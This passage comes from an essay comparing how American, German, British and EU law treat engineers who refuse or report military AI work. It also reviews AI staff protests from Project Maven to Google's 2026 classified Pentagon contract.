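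SB 53 gives safety staff part of this, including the anonymous channel inside large companies, but it does not protect disclosure to the public, the most contentious demand. The letter did not ask for a right to refuse work, although Kokotajlo and several others who signed it had resigned over how OpenAI was handling safety. The signatories wanted above all to inform people outside the companies, and quietly withdrawing from a project does not do that.

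### The engineer in four states

| Law | Protects refusing | Protects reporting |
|---|---|---|
| *Pierce*, New Jersey | If the work would violate a clear mandate of public policy | On the same condition |
| *Sabine Pilot*, Texas | Only if the work is a crime and the refusal is the sole reason for dismissal | No |
| CEPA, New Jersey | If the employee reasonably believes the work is illegal, fraudulent or against a clear public policy on health, safety, welfare or the environment | On the same condition |
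| Labor Code 1102.5, California | If the work would break a law or regulation | If there is reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken one |
| Section 740, New York | If the employee reasonably believes the work is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public | On the same condition |
| Title VII, federal | If the objection is religious or a moral belief of similar strength, unless accommodating it is a substantial burden | Not reports of danger |
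| SB 53, California | No | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the Act, by safety staff |
| Defence contractor law, federal | No | Dangers and breaches of law on Pentagon contracts |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | No | Dangers from AI and breaches of federal law |

An engineer in San Francisco who believes that AI should never select military targets has almost no protection for refusing, unless that belief counts as religious under Title VII's broad definition. The work is lawful, so neither section 1102.5(c) nor the public-policy exception applies. An engineer in Austin would also have almost no protection. In either city, the engineer would do best to ask for a transfer and hope that the company agrees, as Ortho did at first.

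In New York or New Jersey, the result could depend on the reason for the objection. An engineer with test results showing that the model mistakes ambulances for military trucks can describe a specific danger. In New Jersey, the engineer would also have to find a rule that the company was breaking, which is harder. Neither statute is much help to an engineer who objects to the model because it works well.

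A pacifist can use Title VII in all four states if the employer is large enough. The employer may ask about the belief and will probably look for signs that it is new or political. Earlier work for the armed forces would weaken the engineer's claim, although *Thomas* supports people who draw a line within their own work.

An engineer who keeps working and reports the project has more options than one who refuses, especially if the customer is the Pentagon. In that case, federal law protects a report of a specific danger to the public from any of the four states. A weapon that kills its intended targets does not fit that description well, so the report would have to be about faults in the system or unlawful use.

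Employees who win may still not get their jobs back. Courts usually award money in public-policy cases, though the New Jersey, New York and California statutes also allow reinstatement. Cases can also take years. Mariani waited five years to win the right to a new trial, and New Jersey's highest court upheld Mehlman's award in March 1998, more than eight years after Mobil dismissed him.

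## Refusing and reporting under German, British and EU law

By default, American employers can dismiss workers without a fair reason, but German and British employers need one once an employee has worked for them long enough. In Germany this protection generally begins after six months, in workplaces with more than ten employees. In Britain it begins after two years, falling to six months on 1 January 2027. If the engineer with the targeting assignment works in Berlin or London, the dispute is mostly about whether refusing the work gives the company a fair reason to dismiss them.

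### The doctors who refused to work on a drug

A German employment contract usually describes the job in general terms, and the employer fills in the details by giving instructions, which must be fair to both sides. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, does not bind private companies directly, but labour courts use it to decide what is fair. Article 4 makes freedom of conscience inviolable, so employees may not have to follow an instruction that ignores their serious moral conflict.

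In 1984 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, applied this reasoning to a printer who refused to print advertising for books he thought glorified war. Its ruling of 24 May 1989 (2 AZR 285/88) was about research.

Beecham, a British drug company, was developing a substance to suppress vomiting, which could help cancer patients, who are often sick during chemotherapy and radiotherapy. But radiation from a nuclear explosion also makes people vomit, and an internal paper had noted that a treatment for radiation sickness could have a significant market in a nuclear war. Doctors in the research department of Beecham's German subsidiary concluded that armies would use the drug to keep irradiated soldiers fighting, and that this would make nuclear war seem easier to wage. They refused to work on it, and the company dismissed them.

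The Federal Labour Court set aside a lower court's judgment in the company's favour and sent the case back. It held that an employer may not assign work that puts an employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience. The judges did not have to decide whether the doctors were right about the drug. But they also held that a company may dismiss an employee in this position if it has no other work to offer. Kort (1990), in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, discussed the ruling under the heading "Gewissensentscheidung und Kündigungsschutz" (decision of conscience and protection against dismissal).

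The German doctors did not have to identify a public policy that the research violated. Grace Pierce had lost her case over her company's drug research in New Jersey nine years earlier because she could not identify one. The company and the doctors were both right about the substance's possible uses. It later became granisetron, a common medicine for cancer patients, and American military handbooks on radiation casualties have also recommended it.

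### What counts as a decision of conscience

German courts use a subjective test for decisions of conscience. The Munich Labour Court's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026) defines such a decision as any serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, that a person experiences as binding and unconditional in a particular situation and could not act against without serious moral distress.

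Employees have to explain the conflict and state clearly which duties it affects. If the facts support a genuine conflict, judges do not assess how important or sensible the conviction is. The engineer would not have to show that AI targeting is unlawful or that other people object to it. A general dislike of the arms trade would be too vague unless the engineer could explain why it rules out this particular task.

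Courts also consider when an employee first raises conscience. In *Blumberg v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 2008), a doctor who wrote expert reports for Bavarian health insurers had refused in 1999 to examine an apprentice whom one of the insurers might hire. He told his employer that he feared a "possible bias" if he later had to work with her. After his dismissal, he argued in court that he had faced a moral dilemma. The Munich Labour Court believed him, but the appeal court did not, partly because he had at one point been willing to do the examination. The European Court agreed that his refusal did not express "a coherent view on a fundamental problem". An engineer who first pleads a heavy workload and mentions conscience only after a warning letter could also lose.

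### The major and the software

The German case closest to the engineer's is that of a major described in *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* (2005), a report by the German broadcaster DW. He stopped work on a military software program in April 2003 because his superiors could not guarantee that it would not support the American-led war in Iraq. Germany opposed the war, but its soldiers were guarding American bases in Germany, and the government let American military planes cross its airspace. The major argued that he would be helping the war effort by updating the software.

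A military court demoted him to captain in February 2004. He appealed, and so did the military's lawyer, who wanted him dismissed from the service. In June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court restored his rank. It held that an order could not override his freedom of conscience, and that he did not need to have applied for formal conscientious objector status.

Like many people who work on general-purpose software, the major could not prove where his work would end up. It was enough that his superiors could not rule out the use he objected to. He had made a career in the army and objected to a single war, so a German court should not require an engineer to be a pacifist. However, the Basic Law binds the army directly because it is part of the state, whereas a private company has its own constitutional freedom under Article 12 to run its business. A labour court has to weigh that freedom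 against the engineer's conscience.

### The shop assistant and the drinks aisle

The Federal Labour Court did this weighing in *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011). The employee had worked for a retail company since 1995, first in its car wash and, after that closed, as a general assistant in its department store. In February 2008 his managers told him to work in the drinks section. He refused because he understood his Muslim faith to forbid even putting alcohol on shelves. The company dismissed him within days, first without notice and then, as a precaution, with notice.

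The company argued that he had handled drinks before without complaint. He replied that his conscience had troubled him since 2006 and that he had now decided to follow his religion strictly. The judges held that the conflict was no less serious because his convictions had changed. Because the instruction was unfair to him, it did not bind him, and refusing it was not a breach of contract.

The company could still dismiss him for a reason connected with his person, which does not imply fault, if it could not find him other useful work without considerable difficulty. He had suggested working in toiletries, fruit and vegetables, household goods or bakery products. The company said that some of these sections needed specialists. The lower court had not established who was right, so the case went back to it. The distinction between fault and personal reasons matters in practice because the state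 can withhold unemployment benefit for up to twelve weeks from someone who lost a job through misconduct.

The judges also set limits that would matter to the engineer. An instruction is binding until the employee tells the employer about the conflict. The employer may sometimes expect a short notice period, or ask the employee to set the conviction aside temporarily, if important interests require it. Employees who knew when they signed the contract that their beliefs would prevent them from doing any of the work usually cannot rely on those beliefs later.

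This weakens the argument that the employee knew what the job involved. An engineer who joined Helsing, a German maker of military AI, as a convinced pacifist would have little protection. One who became a pacifist after three years there could refuse the work, but Helsing would probably have no civilian project to offer and could then dismiss the engineer with notice.

The law firm GÖRG criticised the ruling from the employer's side. It said companies could write very narrow job descriptions, so that they would have no other work to offer anyone who refused and the dismissal would be valid. It thought this would be bad for both sides, since employers could no longer move staff around and staff would be easier to make redundant. AI companies have a further reason to avoid narrow contracts, since their projects change quickly.

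### The camouflage tram

In the most recent German case, the court accepted that an employee's objection was sincere and still ruled for the employer. Since August 2024 one of Munich's trams has carried army camouflage and the recruiting slogan "Mach was wirklich zählt" (do what really counts). In January 2025 three drivers wrote to management that they could not drive it for reasons of conscience. The company replied that everybody had to drive the tram assigned to them.

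One of the three, whom the state had recognised as a conscientious objector in 1993, was on the camouflage tram on 30 May 2025. He radioed the control centre, which arranged a swap at the end of the line. The company sent him a formal admonition, and he sued to have it removed from his file. The two sides settled that part of the case, but the company also asked the Munich Labour Court (ArbG München) to declare that he had to drive the tram, and the court did so on 20 May 2026.

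The court did not doubt that his distress was real, since he had gone to the management in advance and asked for a solution. But it reasoned that armed service is at the core of a pacifist's conscience and that other acts carry less weight the further they are from that core. It placed driving a tram with an advertisement on it at the edge. The court also considered that he had been on that tram once in about 21 months, and said it would have to assess a regular assignment differently.

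Against this, the court weighed the trouble for the company. Keeping one driver off one tram would have been reasonable to ask. But the company would have had to treat its roughly 5,000 employees equally, and others might refuse to drive or repair vehicles because of their advertisements. Two more drivers already objected to the same tram.

This last argument is worrying for objectors, because each person's claim weakens as more colleagues share it. After a company such as Google changed its weapons policy, many employees might object at once, and the employer could say it could not accommodate them all. It is better to compare the number of objectors with the work available.

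The driver has appealed, and the case is pending before the regional labour court. His lawyer, Gabriele Heinecke, argues that the tram company cannot invoke constitutional rights against a citizen because the city owns all of it, according to WSWS's *German court tramples on freedom of conscience to protect military advertising*. WSWS is a Trotskyist news site that campaigned for the driver. Heinecke has some support from the Federal Constitutional Court, which held in 2011 that the Basic Law binds companies under public control in the same way as the state. A victory on this ground would not help the engineer, whose employer is private. Heinecke also objects that the company offered no facts to support its fears about the extra work, and that argument could help an employee of any company.

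On the court's reasoning, the engineer in Berlin has a better case than the driver. Adapting a model to identify targets is much closer to killing than driving an advertisement around Munich, and the engineer would be doing it every day. A large company would probably have to offer the engineer other work. A company with ten or fewer employees could usually dismiss the engineer with notice, because the ordinary rules on unfair dismissal would not apply.

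### Belief and work in Britain

Under British law, an employee who refuses a lawful and reasonable instruction, even for reasons of conscience, commits misconduct, and the employer can usually dismiss them for it after a fair procedure. Employees are safer if the instruction is unlawful. In 1973 a court held that a garage had unfairly dismissed a worker who refused to go along with false entries in its fuel records.

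Employers also may not dismiss someone for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In 1999 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "others" could include the public, in the case of a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. A targeting system still in development is unlikely to be an imminent danger, but a fault in one that soldiers were already using might be.

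The engineer's remaining option is discrimination law. Under section 10 of the Equality Act 2010, employers may not discriminate on grounds of religious or philosophical belief. The test for a philosophical belief comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), in which the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify. The claimant, a property company's head of sustainability, said he had lost his job because of that belief. To qualify, a belief must be genuine and more than an opinion based on the information currently available. It must also concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life, be serious and coherent, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society.

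A belief that machines should never decide to kill would probably pass the British test for a protected belief. A belief that present models are too unreliable to choose targets would probably fail, because it looks like an opinion based on current information. Test results would be the engineer's best evidence in New York, but an objection that depends on them may be weaker in a British discrimination claim than one that doesn't.

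Even a protected belief does not give the engineer a right to refuse tasks. The company would argue that it dismissed the engineer for refusing work and would have dismissed anyone else who refused. The engineer could then claim indirect discrimination, on the ground that the company's rule against refusing work puts people with the same belief at a particular disadvantage. The company can defeat this claim by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Britain has no equivalent of the American duty to accommodate religious practice, but an employer that could easily have moved the engineer to other work will find it harder to show that its rule was proportionate.

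In *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007), a magistrate brought a claim of this kind after asking to be excused from family cases in which he might have to place children with same-sex couples. He lost, partly because the tribunal treated his objection that there was too little evidence about the children's welfare as an opinion and not a belief. It also held that the government was justified in requiring magistrates to hear all the cases that came before them.

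### Four Christians in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights decided the cases of four British employees together in *Eweida v. United Kingdom* (2013). Nadia Eweida worked at a British Airways check-in desk. In 2006 she began to wear a small cross visibly, against the uniform rules, and the airline sent her home without pay. She turned down an office job with no customer contact. The British courts rejected her claim, partly because she could not show that the rule disadvantaged Christians as a group. The European Court ruled five to two that Britain had failed to protect her right to manifest her religion, since the cross was discreet and the airline's wish for a certain image did not outweigh that right.

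The ruling matters to staff at private companies because British Airways is a private company. States must protect employees' beliefs against private employers as well as officials. The court also moved away from older decisions that usually treated an employee's freedom to resign as enough protection. It said the possibility of changing jobs should be one factor in the overall balance.

The other three lost. One was a nurse whose hospital considered her necklace unsafe. The other two objected to part of their work: Lillian Ladele, a London registrar, would not register civil partnerships, and Gary McFarlane, a counsellor at a private organisation, was unwilling to give sex therapy to same-sex couples. Their employers wanted to treat all service users equally, and the court gave the national authorities considerable freedom to put that aim first.

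An engineer who refuses to build a targeting model is not denying anyone a service because of who they are, so the company would need a different justification to override the refusal, such as a shortage of specialists. If an engineer accepts military work in general but refuses a contract with one particular country, the employer will probably argue that the refusal is discriminatory.

### Laws that name the work people may refuse

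In a few fields, legislators have made binding what the 2017 Recommendation only advises. Italy's Law 413 of 12 October 1993 lets doctors, researchers, technicians, nurses and university students declare a conscientious objection to animal experiments. Those who do so need not take a direct part in activities "specifically and necessarily" aimed at animal experimentation.

Job applicants make the declaration when they apply for the post, and students make it to their lecturer at the start of a course. They can revoke it at any time. Nobody may suffer adverse consequences for refusing. Employees in both the public and private sectors have a right to other duties at the same grade and pay, but an employer does not have to create a new post. This right goes further than paragraph 16 of the Recommendation.

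Under section 38 of Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody with a conscientious objection to an activity governed by the Act has any duty, "however arising", to take part in it. The activities include research on human embryos as well as fertility treatment, and the duties include those under an employment contract. In court, the objector has to prove the objection. The section has no provision for alternative work, so a scientist whose laboratory did only embryo research might have a right to refuse but no other task to do.

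Both laws are easy to apply because embryo research in Britain needs a licence and animal experiments in Italy need official authorisation, so laboratory staff normally know when they are taking part in either. There is no comparably clear way to tell which AI work a similar law would cover.

### What an AI version would have to specify

A law that allowed AI staff to refuse "military work" would raise the same problem as the phrase "dual use". Legislators could instead list uses, such as selecting human targets, controlling weapons without human approval, or identifying people in mass surveillance. The law would then need a way to connect a general-purpose model to one of these uses, such as the purpose stated in a contract or in the company's technical documents. The engineer's assignment would easily qualify. But because companies write these documents, the law would also have to cover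 uses that the company knows about and has left out.

Protection may also depend on how close a person's work is to the listed use. The Italian law requires direct participation. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court interpreted a similar clause in the Abortion Act 1967 narrowly, after two senior midwives in Glasgow objected to supervising colleagues who cared for patients having abortions. It held that "participate" meant taking part in a hands-on way, so the clause did not cover delegating or supervising. On that reading, an AI law would protect the person who trains the model on images of vehicles, but probably not the infrastructure engineer who keeps the computers running or the manager who assigns the work.

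The Italian rule that people should object when they apply for the job suits a laboratory that has always used animals, but it would not have protected people who joined Google while the company pledged not to build AI for weapons. An AI law would need to let staff object again whenever their company takes on a new kind of work. If the work is secret, the company could still tell staff enough to let them decline before they receive classified details.

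Legislators would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Under the Italian law a declaration is enough, whereas section 38 can require evidence in court. A declaration is simpler but easier to abuse, although the prospect of losing interesting or well-paid work would discourage some abuse.

Finally, the law would need a rule for companies that have no other work to offer someone who refuses. One solution would be severance pay, modelled on the French journalists' clause. It would cost a start-up money at a bad time, but less than a guaranteed job would. A law that covered only employees would also leave out the freelance data labellers, so section 38's "no person" is a better model than a list of professions.

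### Reporting under EU law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, data protection and public procurement. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025.

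Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If the employer later dismisses or demotes a whistleblower, it must prove that the report was not the reason. The directive also covers contractors, subcontractors' staff, job applicants and former employees, so a data labeller at an outsourcing firm could use it. An employer cannot remove these rights by contract.

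People may go to the press if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. They may go straight to the press if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities would punish them or do nothing.

The directive protects reporting, not refusing, because it defines retaliation as a response to a report or a public disclosure. It would also do little for the engineer on the targeting project. The AI Act excludes purely military systems, so they can't breach it. German law, which has implemented the directive since 2023, excludes reports that contain information about the defence ministry's military affairs. The engineer could still report a breach in the underlying model. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A safety tester who knew the company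 had skipped this assessment and reported it would have a strong claim to protection.

People whose reports fall outside the directive can sometimes rely on freedom of expression. Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse at a Berlin home for elderly people, told her managers repeatedly that the home had too few staff to care for its residents properly. In 2004 she filed a criminal complaint, and the company dismissed her the following year. The German courts upheld the dismissal. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated her freedom of expression, because the public interest in the information outweighed the company's interest in its reputation. Her earlier reports to managers also counted in her favour.

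### Reporting under British law

Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and relies on its Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, and a danger to "the health or safety of any individual".

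The last of these applies even if nobody has broken the law and the danger is in another country. Taken literally, it covers an engineer who tells a manager that the targeting model mistakes ambulances for military trucks, even if the strikes take place in the Middle East. It might even cover an engineer who reports that the model works and will kill people, although a tribunal could doubt that this would be news to the manager of a weapons project. Information about an intended use that the company had concealed would be more valuable.

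The protection applies from the first day in the job, and compensation has no upper limit. The conditions for protection depend on who receives the report, and they are easiest to meet when workers tell their employer. Workers who tell a regulator on the government's list must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that regulator's remit. No British regulator has a general remit over AI. Telling a newspaper must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, and the worker must usually have told the employer first or have good reason to fear punishment or a cover-up. Workers lose the protection if they commit a crime by disclosing the information, as they may under the Official Secrets Act.

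The law distinguishes strictly between reporting and acting. In 2006 the Court of Appeal held that a school could discipline a teacher for breaking into its computer system to prove that it was insecure, although he had a right to report the weakness. Likewise, the company may not punish the engineer in London for the warning about ambulances, but it could still give the engineer a formal warning for declining the next assignment.

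### DeepMind's lifelong clause

A contract can make staff afraid to speak even where the law protects them. According to Steinhorn, Google DeepMind's contract for researchers contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause that covered negative opinions about the company. DeepMind's staff accepted the clause when they took the job, whereas OpenAI's staff were asked to accept theirs when they left.

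Sofia Liguori made the clause public after resigning on 20 October 2026 over Google's military contracts. She had been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". According to her own research, no other leading AI company had such a restrictive clause.

In the first week of November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving, Breese reported. By 1 December the company was considering amending existing contracts retroactively, according to Steinhorn.

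An amendment would give more protection than the executive's promise. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to use its contractual rights if someone has relied on it, but the company can sometimes withdraw it with reasonable notice. The executive's promise, as reported, also covers only people who have left, so an engineer who criticises the targeting project while still working on it could face discipline. Staff outside Britain would find it harder to rely on a statement made to their British colleagues.

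British law already voids any contract term to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so DeepMind could not have used the clause against someone who properly reported a danger to a regulator. But the law protects disclosures of information, and a former employee who says that Google should not sell AI to armies is giving an opinion. Without Google's promise or a new contract, that person would have to argue in court that a lifelong ban on criticism was unreasonable.

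## What protests and resignations have changed, from Project Maven to 2026

Few of the AI staff who objected to their employers' military work between 2018 and 2026 relied on the law. They signed letters, occupied offices or resigned, and the results are the best available evidence on whether refusing changes what companies build. A protest can end one company's part in a project while another supplier continues the work, so judging each case means looking at what happened to the project as well as what the company did.

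### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could detect and label objects in the footage, at first in 38 categories. Google joined that September as a subcontractor, and its engineers adapted TensorFlow, the company's open-source machine-learning software, to the task. Managers told staff that the contract was worth $9 million. Internal emails that later reached the press mentioned $15 million and the prospect of much larger military contracts.

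Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused an assignment earlier that year to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's systems from outside networks. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military work. After hearing the engineers' objections, a senior executive postponed the feature. This is the closest parallel to the engineer who refuses the targeting assignment, except that nine respected colleagues refused together. Their refusal did little more than delay the work, since Google has since built an air-gapped cloud and sells it to the American government for classified work.

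The wider protest began after the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in Maven in March 2018. By early April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology". Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* quotes their reason: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They also wrote that Microsoft and Amazon's participation "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", because billions of people trusted the company in their daily lives (Common Dreams, 2018).

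Google first defended the contract. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a companywide meeting, and a spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain the work, which it called "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. The protest continued, and the number of signatures passed 4,000 by May. Academics also wrote an open letter, organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who campaign against autonomous weapons. One of the letter's first signatories republished it as *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018).

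About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven. The Week's *Project Maven* describes them as staff who worked on the project, while Gray (2018), in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, describes them only as Google employees. If The Week is right, they had a strong claim to the right to withdraw from the project, but left the company instead.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Google completed the existing contract, and The Intercept reported in March 2019 that the next contractor would use ordinary Google cloud services for part of the work.

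### The 2018 principles

Six days after Greene's announcement, Pichai published a list of things Google would not do with AI. Google's *AI Principles* ruled out weapons "or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google would still go ahead with other harmful technologies if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

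The weapons clause had no such balancing test, which made it the most useful part of the list for an objector. An engineer told to adapt a model for targeting could have cited it. But a general-purpose model has no single principal purpose, so the clause left Google free to sell one to an army. Pichai said military work would continue in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that he did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles.

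They did affect at least one large contract. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract, known as JEDI. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

### What became of Maven

Palantir, a data-analysis company that does much of its business with governments, took over a large part of Maven, and Amazon and Microsoft won related contracts. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. That May the army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and proposes targets. A year later the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, more than a hundred times what Google said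 its own Maven contract was worth.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

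The 2018 protests at Google changed what the company built but did not stop Project Maven. They may have delayed it, but nobody has published evidence of a delay. Nothing public shows that Google's engineers would have built a safer system, or that the fault at Minab was in the software, so Minab does not clearly support the argument that less careful people take over when conscientious ones refuse.

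### Letters at Amazon and Microsoft

Staff at other companies followed the Maven example within weeks. In June 2018 Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, to stop selling facial recognition to the police and to stop hosting Palantir's software for the immigration authorities. Amazon carried on with both. It suspended police use of its facial recognition in June 2020, after a police officer's murder of George Floyd led to nationwide protests, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. The timing suggests that events outside the company mattered more than the employees' request.

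In October 2018, Microsoft employees published an anonymous letter asking the company not to bid for JEDI. Microsoft bid and won the contract in 2019. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after Amazon challenged the award in court. In December 2022, the Pentagon split a replacement worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. That brought Google back to Pentagon cloud work about four years after it left the JEDI competition.

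In February 2019 Microsoft workers wrote a letter asking the company to cancel a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, its augmented-reality headset, for soldiers, saying they "did not sign up to develop weapons". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies. In 2021 the army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Technical problems did more than the letter to end Microsoft's role. Soldiers who tested the headsets complained of headaches and nausea, and in 2025 the weapons company Anduril took over the programme.

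Microsoft had also offered to let objectors look for a different team, but it has not published how many people used the offer. Some may have got what they wanted by quietly moving to other work, without press coverage.

### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's government. Breese reported that the contract barred both companies from shutting the services down or denying them to particular government bodies. Giving in to staff who wanted to end the work would therefore have meant breaking the contract, whereas Google could leave Project Maven by letting a small contract expire.

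Hundreds of Google and Amazon employees signed a letter against Nimbus in October 2021. On 16 April 2024 Google staff held sit-ins at the company's New York offices and in the Sunnyvale, California, office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. The police arrested nine people, Google dismissed about fifty employees, and the contract continued.

After the dismissals, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter on 16 May asking Google to give up its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In August one signatory told *Time* that the group had received no meaningful response.

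Google has said that Nimbus is not for highly sensitive or classified military work. But Breese reported that training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli government departments, including the defence ministry, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Staff could not check how the ministry used them, which made it hard to either prove their objection was justified or withdraw it.

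On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The bans were the most concrete result of the Maven protest and had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the change. Staff had no part in the decision, and many at DeepMind turned to a trade union afterwards.

Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, disputed this in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, arguing that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. The new test is apparently whether the benefits of a use substantially outweigh the harms. In 2018 Google had applied a similar test to harmful technologies in general, but not to weapons.

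### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft staff organised a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, against the company's sales to the Israeli military. Hossam Nasr, one of the founders, had worked on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, without knowing that the Israeli military was using it. In late October 2024 he held a vigil on the Microsoft campus for people killed in Gaza, and the company dismissed him by phone the next day, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In 2025 Microsoft dismissed employees who interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event in April and others who joined a sit-in at Brad Smith's office in August.

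In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. In August The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Smith told staff that a new review had found evidence for parts of the report, and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

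This is the clearest case since Maven of a company giving protesters part of what they wanted, and it came weeks after Microsoft dismissed several of them. Smith credited The Guardian's reporting, which had described a specific breach of Microsoft's terms. The company could act on that breach without accepting the protesters' wider case. The campaign probably helped by making the story harder to ignore, but the evidence does not separate its effect from that of the reporting. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, and The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

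### Anthropic's refusal and its rivals' staff

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and lost its government contracts as a result. Its leaders made that decision, so the case shows little about what staff can achieve by refusing. But it gave staff at other companies a specific demand to make. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their employers to refuse the same terms.

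Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures in a day or two. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with other Google and OpenAI staff. Turner wrote in a shorter article for Transformer that Dean had broken with the company line by signing. The New York Times reported that the signatures worried some officials, who feared that Google might agree to a contract and then withdraw again. Turner believes this added to the Pentagon's hesitation about Google, and the report supports this, though Google signed a contract within two months.

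OpenAI's staff may have had more effect on a contract's wording. After the company's deal with the Pentagon, employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Nolan reported that Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee that the government would not use its models for some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI has published only part of the contract, so unpublished clauses may weaken that guarantee.

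### Google's classified contract

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon within hours. A researcher told Nolan that the letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, and that some colleagues had never heard of it because the company had not told staff about the deal.

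Under the contract, the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use the government wants. On that reading, an engineer assigned to targeting work could have to remove a safeguard that a colleague built.

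Turner had tried for two months to prevent this. He thought that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but might care if ten who were hard to replace did, above all Dean. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on government contracts. A review body would advise on each contract, and the company would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report if management overruled that advice. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an assessment. He accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms, but argues that Google could then have declined the contract.

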